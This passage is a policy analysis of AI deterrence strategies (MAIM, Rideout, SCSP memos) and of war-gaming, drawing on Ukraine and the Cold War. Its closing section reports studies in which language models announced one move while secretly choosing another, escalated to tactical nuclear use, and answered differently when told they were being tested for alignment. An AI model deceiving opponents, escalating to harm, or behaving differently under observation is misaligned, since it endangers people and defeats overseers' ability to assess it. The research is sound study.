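Soviet commanders took this seriously. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, said that new conventional weapons were approaching weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness. The second offset therefore changed what the Soviet military expected from a war. It is much harder to say whether it prevented a war, since nobody has shown that Moscow would otherwise have invaded Western Europe.

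SCSP acknowledges that repeating the method would be harder now that private companies lead in most of the important technologies. The military would have to find and adapt commercial products faster than rivals who can often buy or copy the same ones. SCSP's proposed Joint Futures Command would study new technologies, help design forces around them, and have its own budget for buying some of the equipment.

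### Fielded, visible and relevant

By SCSP's count, the United States spends more on its military than the next ten countries combined, but neither that spending nor its technological lead prevented the recent failures of deterrence that SCSP cites. A technological lead deters an adversary only if the armed forces have the new weapons, the adversary knows about them, and they would make a difference in the dispute.

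Getting weapons to the forces is slow even when the technology exists. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years through its Replicator program, but it reportedly had hundreds by the deadline. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), Stanford political scientist James Fearon expects similar delays with AGI because new ideas must go through engineering, production and training before forces can use them. He suggests that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defense industry far more efficient, and that this depends more on political and organizational skill than on the AI.

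Showing a new weapon to an adversary can also reduce its value. In 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the United States was developing stealth aircraft but kept the details secret, so Soviet leaders could worry about the aircraft without learning how to detect them. A cyberweapon is harder to advertise because if the United States proved that it could shut down a Chinese command network, Chinese engineers would look for the flaw and repair it. Much of what AI adds to a military is software, so advertising it may be more like advertising a cyberweapon than a stealth aircraft.

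The Korean War shows that a technological lead may not deter an attack if it has little relevance to the conflict. In June 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful, but North Korea still invaded South Korea. Similarly, in the Taiwan Strait, the number of anti-ship missiles within range would probably matter more to Beijing than which country had the better language model.

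AI could still help on the battlefield. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favor defenders, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground, and an invasion fleet would be even more exposed. However, if China obtained such targeting first, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war, since their bases there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. Fearon proposes making missile forces harder to find by using submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, which the United States could do with current technology.

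He also thinks AI might deter attacks without giving either side a lead. If both sides can penetrate each other's military networks, neither can be sure that its own systems will work on the day of an attack. That should discourage highly complicated operations such as an amphibious invasion.

A technological lead also lasts only until the adversary adapts. China watched American precision weapons defeat Iraq in 1991, then built missiles that threaten the bases and aircraft carriers from which the United States would launch such weapons. SCSP can reply that this is why the United States must keep innovating, and it wants the armed forces to train with new equipment and combine it with older weapons and those of allies. This is a good argument for quickly buying new weapons and training with them, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that investing in technology is itself a deterrence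 strategy.

### Why a race gives rivals a new motive

The danger in a race to AGI is preventive attack, in which a state tries to weaken a rival before the rival becomes too strong to resist. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers it the most relevant path from such a race to war. The attacker could target chip factories, data centers, power lines, AI models or the people who build them. It could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins, as states have done or considered doing to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons.

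AGI enthusiasts have claimed that it could give its owner unstoppable offensive weapons, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth and the ability to manipulate other countries' politics. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes countries will need more than a few years to use it widely. But he argues that leaders' beliefs matter more for deterrence than the facts. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is a year from permanent superiority may be as tempted to attack as one that is right.

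American officials could react in the same way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended a US response to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how they defined AGI, so the lack of an agreed definition could make a crisis worse.

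None of this means that China is planning to attack. Mueller points out that Beijing might prefer to follow closely, steal what it can, and overtake the United States in using the technology. In that case, bombing American data centers would destroy research it hoped to benefit from. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private laboratory.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, in the opening essay of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI. She argues that moving quickly and openly could shorten that period and give both sides similar expectations. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness,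 but a government that thinks it is close to winning has a strong reason to hide its progress.

### The AGI memo's options for attack and defense

SCSP's January 2025 AGI memo applied a lesson from cyberwarfare to the risk of hostile AI. The Reagan administration issued a directive on the security of government computer systems in 1984, but in SCSP's view the country organized for cyberwar much too late. SCSP wanted the National Security Council to prepare options for AGI before they were needed.

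On offense, the council would give the president ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay AGI systems" that a rival had turned against the United States. SCSP's examples were systems that design biological weapons, launch cyberattacks on their own or aim propaganda at Americans. The wording limits the target to AI that has already become a weapon. This limit would be hard to follow in practice, because a model that helps design vaccines may also be able to help design a pathogen. Delaying a system is also most useful before it is finished, when its purpose is least clear.

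SCSP's list of defensive measures is longer and mostly concerns theft. It wanted export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data, stricter security in university laboratories, and mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers. Agencies that try to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons would add AGI to their work. SCSP also proposed sharing information with other countries and developing common security norms. It left three difficult decisions to the new administration: how to deal with open models that rivals could turn into weapons, what rules should protect model weights (a model's trained values), and how to divide responsibility for AGI between government and industry.

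SCSP did not discuss how Beijing would respond to learning of the attack options, or the possibility that Chinese officials would prepare the same options against American systems. This omission matters because the memo also proposes an AGI cluster on a military base near Washington. Copyright rules and background checks would do little to protect the cluster from a missile or a failed power supply. Mueller advises against creating single points of failure, and one large cluster would nearly be one unless the government spread its work over several sites.

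### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025, two months after the memo, Schmidt published a very different analysis, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focus on superintelligence, which they define as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", a higher bar than AGI.

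Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country that is behind in the race to superintelligence has reason to stop its rival's project. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it controls the superintelligence it builds, and may endanger everyone if it loses control. Large data centers are also vulnerable to sabotage because they are fixed, visible and dependent on electricity. They conclude that other powers would sabotage any bid for sole control, and that governments, knowing this, should be deterred from trying. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

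Sabotage could proceed in steps. A government would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs or have an insider damage equipment. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply. Missile strikes would come near the end. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance so that no one mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also want large data centers far from cities, to limit deaths if somebody strikes one.

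*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for the same reason. It argues that China would notice a huge secure facility in the desert, assume its purpose was dominance, and either sabotage it or speed up its own work. Such a project would be harder to hide than the original was from Germany and Japan, because modern AI development involves thousands of employees, many of them foreign citizens, and enormous purchases of chips and power.

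Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of the position the leading AI powers are already in, not as a call to attack anyone, and they say governments should make it more predictable. This defense is only partly convincing, because they also recommend measures that would keep sabotage possible, which is a policy choice. The other two parts of their strategy are keeping advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists and strengthening the United States in ordinary competition, for example by making more chips and drones at home.

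### Whether the threat would work

Michael Mazarr, another RAND political scientist, doubts that a government could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Advocates of MAIM can answer that a saboteur would only need to damage the leading project, and that corrupting a training run may not require missiles. But such limited sabotage would probably delay a large company by weeks or months, and the saboteur would have to repeat it against a victim now on guard.

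*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts this limit but still finds deterrence promising. Deterrence would slow AI development without stopping it permanently, and it would slow both sides, whereas a country in a race wants to slow only its rival. That could give governments time if they had strong evidence that an AI catastrophe was near or that one country was about to gain decisive power. But deterrence also risks military escalation.

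Timing is a more serious difficulty. An invasion is an obvious trigger for retaliation, but no agreed event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja suggest watching for AI systems that take over AI research and improve their successors with little human help. This is a sensible warning sign, but laboratories can automate research gradually, from writing code to choosing experiments, so there may be no clear moment when AI takes over.

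The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, judges in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China would probably notice and could respond if the last stage of ASI development took months or years. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unprepared, though IAPS would find that surprising because progress has been fairly steady for years.

Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War peaceful. Each superpower could survive a first strike and still retaliate, so neither gained by striking first and both could safely wait. Under MAIM, the country that is behind has to act before the other finishes, because its threat may become worthless if it waits too long. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side searches the other's AI program for signs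 of danger.

A country that is behind in the race to AGI might not be helpless if it waited, because it would still have nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike reliable. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers at random and keep control systems off any network, and the attacker could never test the whole operation beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as an uncrewed submarine near a port. IAPS expects even an early superintelligence to have trouble disabling an adversary's arsenal before the adversary reacts.

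If nuclear weapons would still protect China from an America with superintelligence, a crisis would be less urgent, but Beijing would also have much less reason to risk attacking American data centers. MAIM is most useful if the first superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, but the country that is behind would then also have the strongest reason to strike early and on weak evidence.

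### Riding out the race

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes a strategy intended to make preventive attacks fail. It applies to AI an idea from nuclear planning, in which a country "rides out" an attack if enough of its forces survive to retaliate. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is intended to avoid disaster however AGI develops and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it.

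Mueller's earlier chapter illustrates what resilience involves. The government and companies could intercept attacks, hide important equipment, strengthen buildings and software, and keep spare capacity, including in allied countries. Each kind of target needs its own protection, since a wall built to stop drones won't prevent sabotage by a bribed engineer. Unlike a threat to retaliate, most of these measures don't depend on a promise about future behavior. They also add little to the country's ability to attack, so they should alarm its rivals less than new missiles would.

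Mazarr would add restraint through a plan he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for disruption. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, which would leave time for these measures to work. He concedes that promises alone would accomplish little because the two governments barely trust each other.

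Inspections might make the promises more believable, but they are hard to design. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, note that military and civilian AI often work alike, so a thorough inspector would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading governments and companies that would make military AI recognizable, perhaps by giving it separate hardware or digital watermarks. A rival could then tell more easily whether a new data center served a bank or a missile command, though it would still worry that someone might copy a model from one to the other.

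The main objection to Rideout is its cost. Facility owners pay for protection in advance, and an adversary can still attack whatever remains unprotected. American AI companies own most of the facilities, and they may resist spending money or slowing down to guard against an attack that might never come. Jackson (2026) offers a partial answer in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that accidents will be a normal part of using AI and that even a modest advantage in coping with them could compound into a decisive competitive edge. A backup power system, for example, is easier to justify if it protects against ordinary failures as well as sabotage.

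Advocates of MAIM instead object that Rideout would protect the facilities whose vulnerability is supposed to discourage a bid for dominance. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post presenting *Superintelligence Strategy*, prioritizes security against terrorists over security against superpowers. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be ballistic missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

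Strong protection against sabotage could leave a rival to choose between attacking American AI with missiles and doing nothing. There is a real danger that it would use missiles, but it could also do nothing. Mueller thinks major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how much damage they would do, while small, deniable attacks are harder to prevent. Strong protection would probably make an attack on American AI less likely, but more destructive if it came.

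Rideout offers less protection against an AI system that escapes its developers' control. MAIM is meant to discourage reckless projects as well as hostile ones, whereas Rideout does not limit the pace of development. Mazarr's version of resilience includes work on keeping AI under control, but a country that felt safe from attack could still build a dangerous system itself.

### An illustrative calculation

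A simple model shows how these strategies work against each other. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anyone's real intentions. Suppose a rival attacks the leading country's AI program if

s × p × D > c

Here *s* is the chance that the attack stops the leader, and *p* is the probability the rival assigns to the leader gaining lasting dominance if not stopped. *D* is the rival's loss if the leader gains that dominance, and *c* is its loss from attacking, including any retaliation. Let *D* be 100 and *c* be 40.

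| Situation | s | p | s × p × D | Compared with c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is unsure that the leader will dominate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | No attack |
| The rival becomes fairly sure | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48 | Attack |
| The leader then hardens its facilities | 0.4 | 0.8 | 32 | No attack |

A speech, a leaked memo or a mistaken intelligence report could raise *p* from 0.5 in the first row to 0.8 in the second without any change in the leader's technology. The hardening in the third row would protect against any further alarm, because even if the rival were certain of losing, the figure would reach only 40, which does not exceed the cost.

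Weaker hardening could backfire. Suppose the leader reduces *s* only to 0.5, and the rival takes the new defenses as proof that the leader is preparing to dominate, so *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.85. The value of attacking rises from 30 to 42.5, and the rival attacks. Full hardening can also give a rival that sees construction begin a reason to strike before it ends. If *p* is 0.7, an attack is worth 42 today but would be worth only 28 once the hardening is complete.

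The threat of retaliation deters an attack by raising *c*. In the second row, a believable threat that raised *c* from 40 to 50 would prevent the attack without any hardening. But Mueller notes that *c* is very low for some attacks, especially if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. If *c* is only 5 for a hacking operation, the rival has reason to try it at *p* = 0.8 even with a one-in-ten chance of success, because the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × 100, or 8. The ability to identify attackers is therefore valuable under any of these strategies, because it raises *c* for such attacks.

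MAIM and Rideout also conflict in the model. MAIM depends on *s* staying high, so that the leader expects sabotage and gives up its bid, which keeps *p* low. Rideout lowers *s* so that the rival has little to gain from attacking even if the leader continues. A government that half-adopted both could leave its data centers vulnerable while still racing for dominance, as in the second row.

### Schmidt's two positions

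SCSP promised in its memo that its AGI programs would help secure "dominance for the next century", while Schmidt warned in the paper he co-wrote that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance. The US government thus received nearly opposite advice from the two documents within two months, though SCSP's staff produced the memo and Schmidt may not agree with all of it.

SCSP's memo and the strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues are easier to reconcile if AGI and superintelligence are separate goals. The memo treats AGI as a series of levels and expected the next one in 2025, so the AGI it describes may be much weaker than a system that surpasses people at nearly everything. The United States could then try to lead in useful AI for science, defense and industry, and stop before trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the country to compete hard in chips and military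 equipment. Schmidt has since moved further in this direction. In August 2025, he and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with AGI and should pay more attention to using existing AI.

This reading requires a limit, but SCSP's memo does not specify at what level the programs should stop or how Beijing could tell that they had. Chinese analysts would see a large cluster under a general's command and a stated aim of lasting dominance. The two proposals also conflict on location. SCSP wanted the cluster near Washington for convenience, while Schmidt and his co-authors wanted large data centers far from cities in case of attack.

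The wording would be the easiest thing to change. Mueller advises the country leading the race not to oversell the military power of AGI when its rival is insecure, although he admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so. In the calculation, promising a century of dominance raises *p* without adding to American strength. SCSP could have justified the same research money as a way to cure diseases, repair software and avoid falling behind.

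## Whether crisis management and rehearsing escalation hold the United States back

Estimating when a rival might attack American data centers is a form of escalation red-teaming, since the analyst has to play the adversary. SCSP thinks Washington does too much red-teaming of this kind. If SCSP is right, a government may weaken itself by studying every dangerous response to its AI program.

### Three claims of increasing strength

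SCSP says in the Vision's introduction that managing crises is "no longer sufficient" and that constantly red-teaming escalation is "counterproductive". It adds in the foreign policy chapter that the United States should not "self-deter" from acting against the Axis of Disruptors. To self-deter is to refrain from a useful action for fear of a response that the adversary may never have intended.

Most defenders of crisis management would accept that it is insufficient, and a few examples would be enough to support the claim. From late 2023, the US Navy shot down Houthi missiles and drones over the Red Sea for more than a year. It handled each attack well, yet most large container lines kept sending their ships around Africa.

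To show that red-teaming does harm, SCSP would need cases in which officials studied an adversary's likely response, dropped or delayed a useful action because of what they found, and would have done better without the study. SCSP also describes a "decay of U.S. deterrence" and warns that "risk aversion, and self-doubt" will not intimidate adversaries, which implies that self-deterrence makes deterrence fail. Proving this would also require records or intercepted conversations showing that leaders in Moscow or Tehran noticed American caution and attacked because of it.

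SCSP offers none of this evidence where it makes the claims, citing no study and naming no decision that red-teaming made worse. It also wants Washington to confront its adversaries "with tact and precision", which is hard to do without first working out how they will react.

SCSP instead offers an epigraph from *Prospect for America*, the Rockefeller panels' 1961 book. In that passage, the panels call the risks "great" and write that "by resolutely accepting the risk" of war, "we gain a decent chance to avoid it." This is a serious argument about willpower, but it has no bearing on whether a government should study the risk before accepting it.

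The Korean War, which turned NSC-68 into policy, also shows what can happen when a government studies escalation too little. In early October 1950, Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. American officials thought he was bluffing. General Douglas MacArthur's forces advanced toward the Chinese border, and within three months Chinese troops had driven them back and captured Seoul. American officials needed more red-teaming in this case, though one case cannot show that it usually helps.

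### Weapons for Ukraine

American military aid to Ukraine is the best recent test of SCSP's claims because officials said openly that they were weighing the risk of escalation and eventually approved most of what they had first refused.

| Weapon or permission | Why Washington hesitated | When it went ahead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish MiG-29 fighters | The Pentagon said in March 2022 that Moscow might see a transfer through an American base as escalation | Poland and Slovakia sent their own in spring 2023 | Russia attacked neither country |
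| HIMARS rocket launchers | President Biden did not want to supply rockets that could reach into Russia | June 2022, with shorter-range rockets and Ukrainian assurances | Ukraine hit depots and bridges, and Russia moved supplies farther back |
| ATACMS missiles | Fear of a wider war, and limited American stocks | October 2023, with a longer-range version in spring 2024 | Ukraine destroyed helicopters at two airfields |
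| F-16 fighters | Cost, training time and fear of escalation | Approval in May 2023, first aircraft in summer 2024 | They mainly helped to shoot down missiles and drones |
| ATACMS strikes inside Russia | Fear of direct conflict, and doubts about the military benefit | November 2024 | Putin approved a looser nuclear doctrine, and Russia fired a new missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Dnipro |

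Fear of escalation influenced these decisions. In July 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the administration was withholding ATACMS partly to avoid a third world war. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the Pentagon had secretly modified the HIMARS launchers so that they could not fire long-range missiles. The caution continued under President Trump, who mentioned escalation as well as the needs of American forces when he declined to provide Tomahawk cruise missiles in October 2025.

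The effect of the delays is harder to judge. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv. Russia then mobilized 300,000 men and spent the winter building minefields and trenches in the south, where a Ukrainian offensive failed the following summer. Critics of the Biden administration think ATACMS and F-16s could have made a difference if they had arrived before Russia laid the minefields. Stephen Biddle, a military analyst at Columbia University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that how armies use their equipment matters more than how new it is. The effects of the late deliveries mostly support him, since each weapon helped until Russia adapted.

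These delays came after the invasion of February 2022, so they cannot have caused it. Any argument that self-deterrence led to the invasion must rest on earlier years, and the evidence from those years is mixed. President Obama refused to give Ukraine lethal weapons after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, partly because he expected Moscow to respond with more force than the West would. The first Trump administration sent Javelin anti-tank missiles in 2018, but Russia still invaded four years later.

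### What officials feared in autumn 2022

The danger seemed greatest in the weeks after the Ukrainian breakthrough. Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and said he was not bluffing about using every means to defend Russian territory. On October 6, Biden told Democratic donors that the world had not faced the prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. According to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), American intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50 percent.

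William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in September 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of tactical nuclear use in autumn 2022. He added that he had never thought the West should be unnecessarily intimidated by that risk. The administration acted roughly in line with this view. It withheld ATACMS but kept supplying rockets for HIMARS while Ukraine used them to cut off the Russian troops around the city of Kherson. Sullivan warned Moscow of "catastrophic consequences", and Burns repeated the warning to the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Ankara. Chinese leader Xi Jinping also spoke publicly against the use of nuclear weapons. Russia withdrew from Kherson in November without using nuclear weapons.

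In this case, crisis management and firmness worked together, or at least did not interfere with each other. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether the warnings mattered or whether Putin ever seriously considered a nuclear strike.

### Two readings of the same record

SCSP's supporters can point out that Russia repeatedly threatened grave consequences but did not carry out its worst threats. Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 it used drones hidden in trucks to destroy strategic bombers at Russian air bases. If none of this led to nuclear war, they argue, then the fear of sending an older missile in 2022 was self-deterrence, and Ukrainian soldiers suffered for it.

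Defenders of the administration can reply that Russia did not respond because Washington was careful. It sent weapons in small steps, each slightly more provocative than the last, and watched what Moscow did. Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, described this approach in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2023 as "learning by doing". If they are right, the lack of a Russian response to each step is evidence that the approach worked, and sending the same missiles all at once in 2022 might have provoked one.

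The record fits both readings, because even if each of the five steps in the table had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 77 percent chance that none led to it. The absence of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence of whether the risk at each step was 5 percent or close to zero, although the two would justify very different policies.

Kursk and the attack on the bombers somewhat weaken the defenders' case, because they were sudden, large steps. But Ukraine carried out both alone, while Russia was gaining ground. The most dangerous combination in 2022 would have been a Russian army close to collapse and an American weapon that Moscow blamed for it. That combination no longer existed by late 2024, when Biden allowed strikes inside Russia. The delay may have made the permission safer but less useful.

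### Risk as a bargaining tool

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling developed the most influential argument for accepting risk. He argued that if a nuclear war would destroy both sides, neither can believably threaten to start one over a limited dispute. But a state can believably threaten to do something that might lead to war through accident or loss of control. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

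A crisis then becomes a contest over who will tolerate more shared danger. When the US Navy stopped ships bound for Cuba in 1962, a captain or a submarine crew might have started a war by mistake, and that danger would last until one side gave way. This was enough to put pressure on both sides, even if no one believed that President Kennedy would choose nuclear war.

Russia used the same tactic over Ukraine. Its threats and revised doctrine made helping Kyiv seem riskier, and each American delay rewarded Moscow for threats that were easy to make. If Washington always gives way when an adversary raises the risk, the adversary has reason to keep raising it. This is the best argument for SCSP's position, and it supports the Rockefeller epigraph with a reason other than courage.

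Under the same theory, the threat works only because the danger is real, so a government that uses it has to know roughly how much danger it is creating and when to stop. Schelling ran games on the Berlin crisis for senior American officials in September 1961. He valued such games because even careful people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. Schelling thus supports both accepting risk and rehearsing escalation, whereas SCSP recommends accepting risk but discourages rehearsing escalation.

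In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested some of these ideas by having language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models often reasoned as Schelling would expect. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cultivated a reputation for unpredictability, but this made its opponents distrust it, and it won only a third of its games. Across all the games, opponents backed down only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike, and more often they escalated in turn. Human leaders may behave differently, but the result suggests that raising the risk can fail even when both sides understand the tactic.

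### Whether self-deterrence is real

Scholars use the term "self-deterrence" in more than one sense. In 2016, T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, applied it to nuclear states that refrain from using their weapons because of the harm to their reputation and the long tradition of non-use. Few people would want to end that kind of self-deterrence. SCSP means something closer to an error of judgment, in which officials hold back because of a response they have only imagined.

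Britain in 1938 is a fairly clear example. Its planners had estimated that German bombing could kill 600,000 people in two months. Fear of such bombing was one reason the government let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich, along with weak armies and reluctant allies. That same autumn, German air force planners concluded that they lacked the means for a decisive air attack on Britain. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war.

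In the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders made the opposite error and underestimated the danger of escalation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff favored air strikes and an invasion, and Kennedy held back partly for fear of a Soviet response. American officials learned only three decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear warheads, some of them for use against an invasion.

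Self-deterrence is therefore real, but officials cannot recognize it at the time from how afraid they are. Fear was high in both cases, but it was excessive in one and still too small in the other. The difference lay in the adversary's plans and weapons, which leaders could not check but historians later could. For Ukraine, the decisive Russian records remain closed. Russia also had thousands of nuclear weapons and kept threatening to use them, so to the extent that those threats held Washington back, this may simply have been ordinary deterrence rather than self-deterrence.

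If American analysts regularly overestimate their adversaries' responses, better information about those adversaries would correct the error, but less study would not.

### RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI

There is no historical record of a race to AGI, so researchers have turned to simulated crises. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are the largest published series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on one of the scenarios and describes the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like today's, and usually gets worse in the second of two turns. Note-takers record which judgments the players find hard, and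 which capabilities and plans they wish they had.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, players first receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says its own system has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules to speed up American companies, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow the Chinese program or accelerate the American one, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for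 an understanding with Beijing.

The same two-hour exercise led some players to favor more aggressive measures, so these results do not suggest that rehearsal makes officials timid. However, the exercise only partly tests SCSP's complaint, because RAND writes the scenario in advance and nobody plays the Chinese government. A player could recommend a hostile measure against the Chinese program without facing a reply from an opposing player.

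The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, shows more clearly what such exercises are good for. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players do not know who is responsible. They considered the attack an act of war if China was behind it, and wanted to forestall Chinese moves near Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI agent they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents did it. A government that had wrongly blamed China would by then be preparing to fight it, even though it needed China's help.

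Smith and colleagues also report that the players would take some measures no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. These measures do not make the United States less bold. A president who had them ready could wait for better evidence, or act sooner once it arrived.

Girven, a member of the RAND team, says the team has run 52 sessions across nine scenarios and that the aim is to prepare rather than predict. The series has continued since then, and RAND's April 2026 report, Viral Uplift, covers ten exercises with 119 participants on an AI-generated virus.

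### Why exercises cannot estimate small risks

Many decisions about escalation depend on a prediction that no exercise can supply. Suppose an action would bring a benefit worth 1 and a war would cost 1,000. If the action causes war with probability *p*, its expected value is

1 − 1,000 × *p*

This is positive when *p* is below 0.1 percent and negative when it is above. At 0.05 percent the action is worth 0.5, and at 0.2 percent it is worth −1. A president would have to know whether the risk is above or below one in a thousand, and experts who disagree about whether Russia might have used a nuclear weapon in 2022 cannot estimate it that precisely.

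Six runs of an exercise are also too few to show that the risk of war is low. If none of them ended in war, the true chance of war could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 52 runs without a war, it could still be nearly 6 percent. Ruling out a risk above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs in a row without a war.

Even 3,000 runs would measure only how players behave in a game, where they know that nobody will die. The designers also choose dramatic scenarios to keep the game interesting. How often crises escalate in these games is therefore very weak evidence of how often they would in reality. RAND's researchers are waiting for many more runs of each scenario before they judge which policies are best, and even those runs will mostly show what players recommend.

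An exercise can reveal a path to war that no one had considered, such as blaming the wrong country for a cyberattack. If a cheap measure would block that path, it is worth taking whether the path's probability is 0.05 or 0.2 percent.

### War games with language models

Language models seem to solve the problem of having too few games, because a computer can play thousands. American defense agencies have already begun using such models for planning, so the models' behavior also matters in itself. Findings about that behavior differ widely across recent studies.

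Payne had three models play 21 nuclear crises against one another over 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one model in every game made nuclear threats, and each of the three used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. This may be partly because the rules required every game to have a winner and a concession brought a player closer to losing.

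*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found less escalation. It asked eight models to advise a government in 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the wording to produce about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

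OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games for Payne. Part of the gap arises because the first study counted answers and the second counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model that used nuclear weapons on 2 percent of its turns would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games that long. The rest of the gap is probably due to the setting, since Payne's players faced an opponent that kept pushing and, in 12 games, a deadline. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won 75 percent of the time.

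Small changes in wording also affect models' answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when he added a single sentence telling the models that he was testing them for alignment with human values. With that sentence added, their ratings also depended less on the chance of success and on public support at home. A planner could therefore get different advice by wording the same question differently.

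The models' advice varies even when the question stays the same. Jensen and colleagues put each prompt to each model five times and shuffled the order of the answer choices. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use about 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect what the models had learned about each country's real doctrine.

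With so many answers, a researcher can measure very precisely how a model responds to a certain prompt. But the result changes with the deadline, the wording and the country, and it cannot show whether the risk of a real war is above or below 0.1 percent. Comparisons with people could help, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes systematic comparisons in realistic geopolitical simulations as scarce.

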